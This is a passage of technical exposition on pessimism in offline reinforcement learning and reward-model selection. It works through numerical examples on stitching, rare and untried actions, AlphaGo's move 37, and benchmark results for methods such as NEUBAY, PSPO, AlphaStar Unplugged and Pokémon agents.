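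Yu and colleagues got their best GSM8K results with a heavy penalty on unfamiliar answers, giving unfamiliarity a weight of about 0.8. If the reward score has the remaining 0.2, an answer that is one standard deviation less familiar than another needs a reward score more than four standard deviations higher to win.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats Best-of-N in a simplified model, but they assume that unfamiliar features affect an answer's reward score and not its true quality. The proof therefore doesn't cover answers that are good because of their unfamiliar features.

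The experiments don't report how often the penalty replaced a correct answer, chosen by the reward score alone, with a wrong one. On GSM8K with 512 samples, the penalty raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. It could have done so by correcting about 10 wrong answers per hundred questions and losing no correct ones, or by correcting 15 and losing 5. Counting the lost answers would measure this harm directly, but might understate it for harder tasks, because familiar methods are enough to solve school arithmetic.

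In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of pessimism depends on the question. In their analysis, picking the highest score works better when high scores are rare, because a pessimistic rule would seldom return the few outstanding answers. Pessimism works better when many answers score near the maximum and the reward model is unreliable there. For each question, their method uses the scores to estimate which case applies and sets its pessimism to match. It cannot determine from the scores alone whether a particular high-scoring answer is correct.

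Some answers can be checked directly. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a computer program can be run against a set of tests. If the check is accurate, selection no longer depends on the reward model's estimate, and more samples can only help. A language model that is right 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 500. There is no reason to penalise unusual answers, because the check passes them whenever they are correct. If the tests miss some faults, however, a large enough sample will contain incorrect programs that pass, and selection can again favour wrong answers that score well.

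## Which new strategies pessimism rules out

Pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions that the records barely contain. Whether this rules out a new strategy, including one better than any human's, depends on what is new about it. A valid lower bound can favour a policy that puts familiar actions in a new order, uses an untried action that resembles tried ones, or relies on an action that people rarely take, but not one that uses an action unlike anything in the records.

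### Familiar actions in a new order

Suppose two hospitals treat the same illness in two stages. The first treatment is meant to stabilise the patient, and the second is meant to cure a stable patient. Patients who never become stable do not recover. Each hospital has treated 1,000 people.

| | Stabilised | Cured, among stable patients | Recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
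| Hospital 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Hospital 1's first treatment, then hospital 2's drug | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Pessimistic value iteration finds the combination in the last row, even though no patient has ever received it. The algorithm starts with the second stage. Hospital 2 gave its drug to 500 stable patients, so the margin is about 0.07 and the drug's cautious value is 0.83, compared with 0.45 for hospital 1's drug. At the first stage, hospital 1's treatment leads to the stable state 90 per cent of the time. Subtracting a margin of 0.05 gives the whole combination a cautious value of 0.9 × 0.83 − 0.05, or about 0.70. This lower bound is far above the 45 per cent that each hospital achieved.

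Researchers call this stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different recorded sequences into sequences that the data do not contain. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without new trials.

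The guarantee for pessimism requires the data to cover the new policy's states and actions, but not its whole sequences. The coverage constant C* is only 3.6 here, because the new policy would give hospital 2's drug to 90 per cent of all patients and 25 per cent of the recorded patients received it, a ratio of 3.6. Importance weighting over whole histories would have no usable data, because no patient's history matches the new policy at both stages.

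The gain can be much larger over a longer sequence. Suppose a task has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and there are ten experts. Each expert has a 95 per cent chance of success at a different stage and an 80 per cent chance at each of the others. Each expert completes the task about 13 per cent of the time. A policy that copies the best expert at each stage completes it 60 per cent of the time.

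The calculation depends on "stable" meaning the same thing in both hospitals. Hospital 1 stabilises more people, so its stable patients may include frail ones who would have died in hospital 2. If the records don't show frailty, hospital 2's drug may cure far fewer than 90 per cent of them, and the lower bound of 0.70 could be wrong. A joined policy is therefore reliable only if the records describe patients well enough at the point where its pieces meet.

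The recorded sequences being combined must also have a state in common. *ASTRO* (2025) notes that when the data consist of disconnected fragments, information about rewards cannot pass from one recorded sequence to another. If hospital 2 had given its drug only to patients in a condition that hospital 1's treatment never produced, the Bellman update could not link the two hospitals' records. *ASTRO* tries to build such links with a learned model of how states change, so it relies on the model's predictions for steps that nobody recorded.

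The ant mazes in *D4RL* (2020) test stitching directly, and a method needs more than a preference for good outcomes to succeed in them. Copying scored zero in these mazes, while conservative Q-learning did not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, contrasts value-based methods with the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to continue recorded sequences towards a requested total reward. The network is weaker at stitching because it imitates sequences that occurred, and may not produce a combination that none of them contains.

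What the records need for this is variety, which is not the same as skill. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared copying with a pessimistic algorithm on tasks where the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their regret bounds are

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\quad\text{for copying, and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}\quad\text{for pessimism,}$$

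where S is the number of states, H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps and N is the number of recorded steps. With 50 states, H = 20 and C* = 1.05, the bound for copying never falls below 0.5, because copying reproduces the experts' occasional mistakes. The bound for pessimism is 0.11 with 100,000 recorded steps and 0.03 with a million.

This advantage disappears when the experts never make a mistake and C* is exactly 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method then has a better worst case than copying, up to logarithmic factors, without assumptions about states missing from the records. They also show that a policy learned from sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can outperform one copied from the same amount of expert data, especially on long tasks. A hospital whose doctors disagree may therefore have more useful records for learning a new strategy than one whose doctors all follow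 the same good protocol.

### Untried actions that resemble tried ones

An action with no records can still have a narrow margin if a model connects it to actions that do have records. For linear problems, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

$$\Gamma(x,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i \phi(x_i,a_i)\,\phi(x_i,a_i)^{\top}+\lambda I .$$

Here φ(x,a) is a list of features describing a situation and an action, Λ adds up the features of all the records, λ is a small regularisation term and β sets the degree of caution. The penalty is small when the records contain many actions whose features point in the same direction as the new action's.

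Suppose a clinic has given 50 patients a drug at dose 1 and another 50 the same drug at dose 2, and an analyst assumes that the outcome changes in a straight line with the dose. The features of dose d are then 1 and d. Without the λ term, the penalty divided by β, or relative margin, simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{(d-1.5)^2}{25}} .$$

The margin depends on the number of records and on the dose's distance from the average recorded dose, 1.5. The last two columns of the table show lower bounds for two possible sets of results, assuming that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and that β = 2, which makes the margin two standard errors.

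| Dose | Records | Relative margin | Lower bound if doses 1 and 2 average 1.0 and 1.1 | Lower bound if they average 1.0 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 1.48 |

In both cases the pessimistic rule picks a dose that nobody has taken. When the two recorded doses give similar results, it picks 1.5, which has a narrower margin than either of them because all 100 records help estimate its outcome. When dose 2 does much better, it picks 4, because the line predicts an outcome of 2.5 there, which is high enough to outweigh the wider margin. With a β of 3, dose 2 would beat dose 4 in the second case, 1.08 to 0.97.

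A doctor would have good reason to worry about choosing dose 4. As in the earlier example of treatment strength, the margin is valid only if the straight line is correct. With 5,000 records at each of the two doses, the relative margin at dose 4 would shrink to 0.05, even though nobody would have taken more than dose 2. If the drug becomes toxic at dose 3, the lower bound will be wrong despite the small margin.

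A model that allows the response to curve gives a more sensible answer. Adding the square of the dose as a third feature, with λ = 1 as in Jin and colleagues' theorem, leaves the relative margin at dose 1.5 at 0.12 but raises it to 1.9 at dose 4. More records at doses 1 and 2 could never bring the second figure below 1.6, because two doses cannot reveal a curve. (These figures depend on the units of the dose, since λ limits how large the coefficients can be.)

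At the other extreme, an analyst could use a table with a separate entry for each dose. Records of doses 1 and 2 would then provide no information about any other dose, and the same formula would give doses 1.5 and 4 the same relative margin of 1, compared with 0.14 for the recorded doses. A doctor would find that too cautious for dose 1.5. All three analyses use the same records, so whether pessimism rules out an untried dose depends largely on how similar the analyst assumes it is to the recorded ones.

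Jin and colleagues place no limit on how far the learned policy may differ from the behaviour policy. Some other methods do, and they may rule out an untried action even when a good model predicts its outcome precisely.

### Rare actions

Pessimism rules out an action that people have taken only a few times unless its results are good enough to outweigh its margin. Suppose the usual action is known to succeed half the time, and an analyst wants 95 per cent confidence that a rare action does better. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of √(ln 20/(2n)) after n trials. The table shows how many trials it takes for the margin to fall below the rare action's advantage, and how many records it takes to contain that many trials.

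| True success rate of the rare action | Trials needed | Records, if people take it 1 time in 100 | Records, if they take it 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | 60,000 | 6 million |
| 60% | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 70% | 38 | 3,800 | 380,000 |
| 100% | 6 | 600 | 60,000 |

The number of trials needed falls with the square of the advantage, so pessimism makes small improvements much harder to adopt than large ones. An action that never fails needs only six trials to pass. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because with 150 trials an action that truly succeeds 60 per cent of the time has only about an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to at least 95 per cent would take about 600 trials. On the other hand, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible noise, and a normal approximation would cut the 150 trials to about 65.

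Conservative Q-learning with a fixed α can steer a policy away from a rare action even after the action has worked well in many trials, because the method's penalty does not shrink with more data.

### Move 37

The best-known superhuman novelty comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), a founder of DeepMind, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for the program. He cites the move as evidence that the system could go beyond mimicking experts. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, a figure that presumably came from the program's network for predicting human moves.

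A pessimistic rule that treats each board position separately and learns only from human games would need about 150 trials of move 37 before choosing it, if that move would have won 60 per cent of the time and the usual move would have won 50 per cent. Getting that many trials would take about 1.5 million records of the position. These win rates are invented, since nobody has published the true ones. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and making the bounds hold for all of them at once would raise the requirement to about 430 trials and 4.3 million records.

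Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained an earlier version of AlphaGo on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. Even if all those games had reached the position before move 37, they would have included only about 16 trials of the move. But a position that far into a game has probably never occurred twice, so a rule that counts records position by position would have no data on any move there, usual or unusual.

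AlphaGo found its unusual moves in a different way. Its designers first trained a network to predict human moves, and its predictions were correct 57 per cent of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Next, they took one position from each of another 30 million self-play games and trained a value network to predict the winner from those positions. During a match, the program searched ahead from the current position, using the human-trained network to suggest moves and the value network, together with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions.

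The search added a bonus to moves it had rarely explored. For a move with predicted human probability P that the search has visited N times, the bonus is

$$c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits to all moves}}}{1+N},$$

where c is a constant. After 10,000 visits in total, an unexplored move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.01c. A popular move with a probability of 30 per cent and 5,000 visits has a bonus of only 0.006c. If their estimated values are equal, the program explores the unusual move next. The bonus makes sense in Go because a simulated blunder costs nothing and the rules predict the next position perfectly.

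AlphaGo explored moves optimistically in simulation but chose the move to play more cautiously. It played the move its search had visited most often, rather than the one with the highest estimated value, because Silver and colleagues found visit counts less sensitive to outliers. A move with a high estimated value from only a few simulations would not have been played. This rule still allowed move 37, because by then the search had simulated that move many times.

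Human games alone had been a poor basis for judging positions. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on self-play games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. They explain that successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so 29 million positions provided only 160,000 outcomes. For suggesting moves, however, a network trained on human games did better than the stronger self-play network, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising moves. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and, according to Hassabis, became arguably the strongest player in history.

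Move 37 therefore shows that a strategy can be excellent and almost absent from human records. It does not show that pessimism would have stopped AlphaGo from playing the move, because AlphaGo did not have to choose from those records. It also does not show that a less cautious learner could have found the move in them, since picking the highest estimate among so many rare moves would have risked the optimizer's curse.

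A move's rarity alone is a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. People remember these two moves because they worked. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and most of those that strong players almost never choose are bad.

### Untried actions that resemble nothing in the records

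If no model links an untried action to recorded ones, a lower-bound rule rules it out whatever its true value. For a single repeated decision, the algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues use subtracts a margin of 1 from an estimate of 0, which gives such an action a score of −1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this score is below any value the action could have. Conservative Q-learning with a table lowers the action's estimated value without limit.

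Suppose an untried drug cures everyone in one world and kills everyone in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. If doctors never prescribe the drug, their records will be the same in both. Any method that uses only those records, whether pessimistic, neutral or optimistic, must therefore give the drug the same score in both worlds. An optimistic rule would choose the drug in both, even though it kills everyone in one of them.

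Levine and colleagues put this problem outside the scope of offline reinforcement learning. They write that it may be impossible to discover a highly rewarding region if the data contain no examples of it, and they assume that the data cover such regions well enough.

Knowledge from outside the records can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose doctors have given a drug to thousands of patients, but never to anyone with kidney disease. A pharmacologist knows that the drug's effect depends on its concentration in the blood, and that the kidneys remove the drug at half the normal speed in patients with the disease. Half the usual dose should then produce the usual concentration in these patients, so the existing records are evidence about a treatment that nobody has tried. A pessimistic analyst can use this causal model too, and the lower bound for the half dose may be high.

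The bound can then be wrong if the model is wrong. If the drug also damages weak kidneys, its true value could be far below the bound, and the analyst could not tell this from the records of healthy patients. A cautious analyst might use several causal models, including one with kidney damage, and take the lowest prediction. This protects the patients if the damage is real, but otherwise it denies them a good drug. This dilemma did not arise in Go, because the rules are a causal model known to be exact.

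A prior belief can also give an analyst reason to choose an untried action, and it requires less detail. If nine of the last ten drugs in a chemical family were safe and effective, an analyst has some reason to expect the same of the next one. But a prior that treats all untried actions alike gives a Bayesian agent no reason to pick one of them over another.

### What pessimism costs when there are no further trials

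People often refuse an untried action because they have only one chance to choose, not because they are pessimistic. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and a drug that cures half of those who take it. A new drug, which nobody has taken, cures everyone with probability q and otherwise cures no one.

A neutral chooser wants the highest expected number of cures. If the clinic must choose one drug for all 100 patients, the new drug offers 100q expected cures against 50 for the old one, so this chooser switches only if q is above 50 per cent. A pessimist whose margin allows for total failure keeps the old drug whatever q is. If the clinic can instead give the new drug to one patient and wait for the result, failure loses half an expected cure and success gains 50, so the trial is worthwhile for the neutral chooser whenever q is above about 1 per cent.

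| Chance that the new drug works | Pessimist, no trials | Neutral chooser, no trials | Neutral chooser, one trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 (old drug) | 50 (old drug) | 50 (declines the trial) |
| 10% | 50 (old drug) | 50 (old drug) | 54.6 |
| 60% | 50 (old drug) | 60 (new drug) | 79.8 |

The figures are expected cures. At 10 per cent, the whole loss of 4.6 cures comes from the lack of trials, because a neutral chooser without trials would make the same decision as a pessimistic one. At 60 per cent, pessimism accounts for 10 lost cures and the lack of trials for another 20. Real trials are slower and less conclusive than this one, which reduces their advantage, but the threshold for trying something once is still usually much lower than for adopting it for everyone.

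The objection to pessimism is therefore strongest when the rule ignores a good reason to think that an untried action is better than the usual one. How often this happens depends on why nobody tried the action. When doctors avoid a treatment because they know or suspect it is harmful, its absence from the records is evidence against it. Its absence is little guide to its value when they avoid it because of habit, cost or training. Google said of AlphaGo that it could find solutions which people "have been trained not to play or would not consider", and a pessimistic rule applied to those people's records would tend to rule out the same solutions.

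The records rarely include the reason. The commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake had a lifetime of human games to draw on, and little reason then to rate the move above the usual ones. A neutral chooser with the same information would also have rejected it, but AlphaGo had the results of its own simulated games.

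## Experiments where the best action is rare or missing from the data

A policy that can adapt after deployment has more reason to try an action missing from the data than a fixed policy does. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two levers that each give a reward with a fixed probability. The data contain only pulls of the first lever, which gives a reward half the time.

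The researchers trained an ensemble of networks on these records to predict each lever's payout. The networks' predictions were close together for the first lever and about ten times as spread out for the second. To make an agent pessimistic, they subtracted a penalty proportional to this spread from the predicted payouts. They gave each agent 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulled the first lever every time, whatever the second was worth. An agent with no penalty, trained to do well on average across the networks' predictions, tried the second lever early and then settled on whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the second lever was worse, and much more when the second lever was better.

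Suppose an agent pulls the second lever ten times. If it pays out at least six times, the agent uses it for the remaining 90 pulls. Otherwise, the agent returns to the first lever. The table shows the expected number of payouts under this rule.

| Payout rate of the second lever | First lever only | Second lever only | Ten trials first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 47 |
| 80% | 50 | 80 | 79 |
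| Unknown, all rates equally likely | 50 | 50 | 60 |

In the last row, an agent that must commit to one lever in advance and chooses by highest posterior mean has no reason to prefer either. As with the clinic's untried drug, the gain comes entirely from trials, which the agent here runs after deployment.

The unpenalised agent's choice also depends on what the networks happen to predict about the second lever. The records contain no evidence about that lever, so the networks disagree because their training began differently. If every network had predicted a payout rate below one half, the agent would have had no reason to try that lever.

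### Long simulations instead of a penalty

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to longer tasks with a method called NEUBAY. It trains 100 networks to predict the next state and reward. For each simulated run, it picks one network at random, starts from a recorded state and lets the policy act. The policy has a memory of the run so far, so it can learn to adjust to whichever network was picked, as it would later adjust to the real environment.

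Without a penalty, the method needs another way to control overestimation, and it uses the length of the runs. A target that looks H simulated steps ahead is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^{H}\,Q(\text{situation after } H \text{ steps}),$$

where r̂ is a simulated reward. As H grows, the Q-function's error counts for less. In the earlier example of runaway Q-values, one-step updates grew without limit although the true value was 100. If the simulated rewards are right, ten-step targets settle at about 1,850, 64-step targets at 112 and 256-step targets at 101.

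Small prediction errors accumulate from step to step in long simulations, so NEUBAY ends a run when the 100 networks disagree more than they do about any recorded step. This cut-off is also a form of caution, because it stops the program from relying on simulated events that are stranger than anything in the records, though it doesn't lower the value of unfamiliar actions.

With this cut-off, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps in nearly all the longer tasks. Stricter cut-offs made the runs shorter and the results much worse. On 12 datasets of simulated robots walking and running, the average score fell from 80.1 to 45.1 when runs ended at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement, and to 22.5 at the 90th. The failed versions greatly overestimated Q-values.

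### Where conservative methods still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method on each benchmark. For the robot hand and the ant mazes, the comparison covers only methods that learn a model of the environment.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
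| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The best conservative method had a higher average than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks, but NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with little variety.

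The results on low-quality data only partly fit the bandit example. Random behaviour usually includes a wide range of actions, so random datasets mainly test whether a method can assemble a good policy from poor records, rather than whether it can discover an action missing from them. Adapting during use also explains little of the performance on walking and running. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL tasks. Memory mattered far more in the four ant mazes where NEUBAY had any success. Removing it there lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

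A more direct test of pessimism adds a penalty for disagreement among the networks and keeps the rest of NEUBAY the same. The table leaves out the robot-hand tasks and mazes where the original method scored zero.

| Weight of the penalty | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running | Robot hand | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
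| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Heavy penalties clearly hurt performance, including on six of eight low-quality datasets. But some tasks needed a penalty. The right weight raised the score on one medium-quality hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for that version and kept them for every penalty.

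They chose two of those settings separately for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, which is impossible with logged data alone. The rival methods' published scores were obtained the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring a penalty where safety is critical.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Another method without an uncertainty penalty shows that a policy can still be held back from rare actions by other means. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also train a policy on simulated steps from many models. Their method, PSPO, gives each model T a weight proportional to

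$$P_0(T)\,e^{-\beta F(T)},$$

where P₀ is the prior, β is a positive constant and F is the average squared difference between the current Q-function and the Bellman target calculated with that model. A model gains weight by agreeing with the Q-function. This filters out inconsistent models, but if the Q-function is wrong, the weights can favour models that share its error.

PSPO then maximises the average simulated return minus α times a measure of how far the policy departs from a reference policy μ. The best policy under this objective takes an action with probability proportional to

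$$\mu(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the reference policy almost always takes one action and takes another once in 10,000 times, which is the probability Google gave for a human playing move 37. The rare action's Q-value must be 9.2α higher than the usual action's for the two to become equally likely. If the reference policy never takes an action, PSPO never takes it either, however high its estimated value.

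Lin and colleagues call the method "pessimism-free", and it does not lower value estimates to account for uncertainty. But its effect on a rare action can be similar to that of conservative Q-learning.

Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough policy update raises the average return across the learned models under their current weights. Reweighting the models afterwards can lower that average again, and return in the real environment may differ from return in the learned models.

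### Pessimism and symmetry

Sometimes the data lack a situation rather than an action. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied a simulated arm with two joints. Its shoulder sits on a circle, and its hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so the true values are the same at every rotation. The researchers trained the agent at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at others.

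Suppose the better of two movements is worth 1 and the other 0.5. Subtracting 10 from both values at every position gives −9 and −9.5, which are badly wrong as forecasts but still rank the movements correctly. Subtracting 0.4 from the better movement's value at only two of the four positions also preserves the ranking, since 0.6 is still more than 0.5. But a network trained on these values has to learn a nonexistent difference between positions, and it may rank the movements wrongly at positions in between.

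Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about this contrast for infinitely wide networks trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values:

- If the values respect the symmetry, the resulting policy is optimal in the new situations with high probability, however large the deductions are. The best action must still lead by more than a threshold, which does not depend on the size of the deductions.
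- In some problems, mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry lead to a worse policy than extremely pessimistic values that respect it, even though both give optimal behaviour in the training situations.

They then tested ordinary networks on the arm, with 50 training runs for each setting. The table shows the average return at new positions, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest deduction | Deductions respect the symmetry | Deductions break it |
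|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The structure of the deductions mattered more than their size, as expected from the theorems, but size also had some effect. Larger symmetric deductions went with better results, perhaps because they increased the best action's lead. With the largest asymmetric deductions, the return at the training positions also dropped, to 0.51, so poor generalisation was not the only problem.

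In real logged data, people may have tried an action often in one situation and rarely in an equivalent one, which makes the deductions uneven. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also trained agents with IQL, the method that never evaluates unrecorded actions, on records from a single shoulder position. They compared ordinary training with two ways of teaching the policy about 90-degree turns. One added rotated copies of the records to the training data, and the other penalised the policy network for giving different outputs before and after a rotation.

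| Records | No rotation | Rotated copies | Penalty for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The improvement depends on a symmetry that the analyst has to know in advance rather than learn from the records, and assuming a false one would spread errors to new situations. The experiments cover only one simple task. More importantly for rare actions, the theorems assume that pessimism still ranks a best action first in every training situation, so they don't apply when a penalty has already pushed the best action below a familiar one.

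### StarCraft from human records

Competitive games provide large records of human decisions and a clear standard for superhuman play. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play StarCraft II, a strategy game with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The training data came entirely from 1.4 million games between people in the top 22 per cent of ratings, although the study's rules let researchers run policies in the game to choose settings.

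The successful agents stayed close to human play. They first learned to imitate the recorded actions and to predict who would win from each position under human play. They then used those predictions to improve on the imitation, either once during training or by searching ahead during a game.

The best agent won 90 per cent of its games against AlphaStar Supervised, an earlier program trained only to imitate people. The agents' Elo ratings show that much of this advantage came from better imitation. A difference in Elo rating corresponds to an expected win rate, which is given here for the best agent trained on human records alone.

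| Opponent | Opponent's Elo rating | Expected win rate of the best agent (rated 1578) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | 1171 | 91% |
| New imitation agent | 1380 | 76% |
| New imitation agent, trained further on top players' wins | 1485 | 63% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2968 | 0.03% |

AlphaStar Final had continued to learn by playing new games. It also used a separate network for each of the game's three sides, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is very large. Mathieu and colleagues tested their agents only against other programs.

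Excessive caution probably doesn't explain the gap, because less cautious methods did worse. Q-learning agents lost every game against a built-in opponent that the imitation agent usually beat. When the researchers used value estimates for the policy being learned instead of for human play, the agent improved at first and then got worse. Using search during training made the policy collapse onto a few actions with overestimated values. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed changes that would have made these methods work.

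Restricting the records to strong players did not help by itself either. An imitation agent trained on all 2.8 million sequences, one for each player in each game, beat the built-in opponent 84 per cent of the time. One trained only on about 65,000 sequences from the strongest players won 65 per cent of the time. One trained on all the sequences and then on strong players' wins won 89 per cent. The paper notes that the result of a game is a weak guide to the quality of its moves, since the winner of a game between beginners would lose to the loser of a professional game.

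### Pokémon from human and self-generated records

In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured their agents against people. In a Pokémon battle, each player has up to nine possible actions per turn and cannot see the opponent's whole team. The researchers reconstructed each player's view of 475,000 human battles from public logs, which gave about 950,000 sequences.

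The largest agent trained on these records alone used a cautious objective, imitating recorded actions but giving more weight to those its Q-function rated above the policy's average. Agents trained this way beat pure imitators of similar size. Against people on a public ranking site, the largest had an estimated 41 to 58 per cent chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, depending on the version of the game. That is about the level of a typical player there, while the very best people have a 74 to 90 per cent chance.

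The researchers then had their agents play one another, added the battles to the human records and trained new agents on the combined data. With about four million self-generated sequences, the chance of beating a random human opponent rose to between 64 and 80 per cent, which put the agent in the top tenth of active accounts.

The variety of the new battles mattered. One agent trained further on battles with realistic teams against recent versions of itself. It became much better at beating itself but did not improve consistently against people. The final agent learned from battles with deliberately unusual teams and a range of opponents.

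That agent's objective was still conservative, so its improvement did not require giving up pessimism. It imitated only the actions that its Q-function rated above average, and Grigsby and colleagues found that a more accurate Q-function made this filter stricter. Several things changed at once, so the results don't show how much the stricter filter contributed to the improvement.

Later agents learned from far more self-generated data. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) released about 4 million sequences of human play and 18 million from battles between agents. It describes its strongest agents as competitive with top human players but "less than superhuman". The project page, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, attributes almost all of the agents' improvement to large and varied sets of battles between agents.

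| Agent | Human sequences | Self-generated sequences | Chance of beating a random human opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent on human records only | 950,000 | None | 41–58% |
| Best agent of the 2025 paper | About 1 million | About 4 million | 64–80% |
| Kakuna, December 2025 | About 4 million | About 18 million | 63–82% |

Kakuna's range includes a fifth version of the game, and the researchers measured the ratings at different times. In the oldest version, combinations of agents based on Kakuna, and others based on a 2026 successor, TaurosV0, have reached first place on the public human ranking. TaurosV0 alone had an 83 per cent chance of beating a random opponent, which is within the range of the best human players.

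No published agent appears to have surpassed the best human players by learning from human records alone. The clearest successes came from agents that played new games during training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community considers its best ever. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

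These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of trying new actions, because self-play can also supply much more data and use much more computing power. Training AlphaStar Final took several orders of magnitude more computing power than training the agents limited to human records.

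## Fallbacks, mentors and trials for untested strategies

When an organisation's records don't contain enough evidence to support a promising strategy, it can keep its current policy, leave doubtful decisions to a person, or try the strategy on a small scale. Most organisations cannot test it by playing millions of practice games.

### Keeping the current policy by default

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that replaces the current policy only if a new one passes a statistical test. The user chooses a minimum value, usually the current policy's value, and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", and the chance that it returns a policy worth less than the minimum is at most δ.

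The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one candidate policy. It then computes that candidate's lower confidence bound from the other four fifths and returns the candidate only if the bound reaches the minimum. The number of policies searched therefore does not affect the error rate.

Suppose the organisation with 20 noisy candidates knows that its existing policy is worth 1.0 and uses this test with δ = 0.05. If every candidate is worth 0.9, it switches to a worse policy about 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with over 99.9 per cent when it picks the highest estimate. But if one candidate is worth 1.5, the organisation adopts it only about 9 per cent of the time. Using a fifth of the records, it selects that candidate about one time in five, and the test then rejects the candidate more than half the time.

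The guarantee holds even when a policy takes unsupported actions. Thomas and colleagues rescale total rewards so that they are never negative, which makes importance weighting underestimate the value of a policy that relies on such actions. The policy will therefore probably fail the test.

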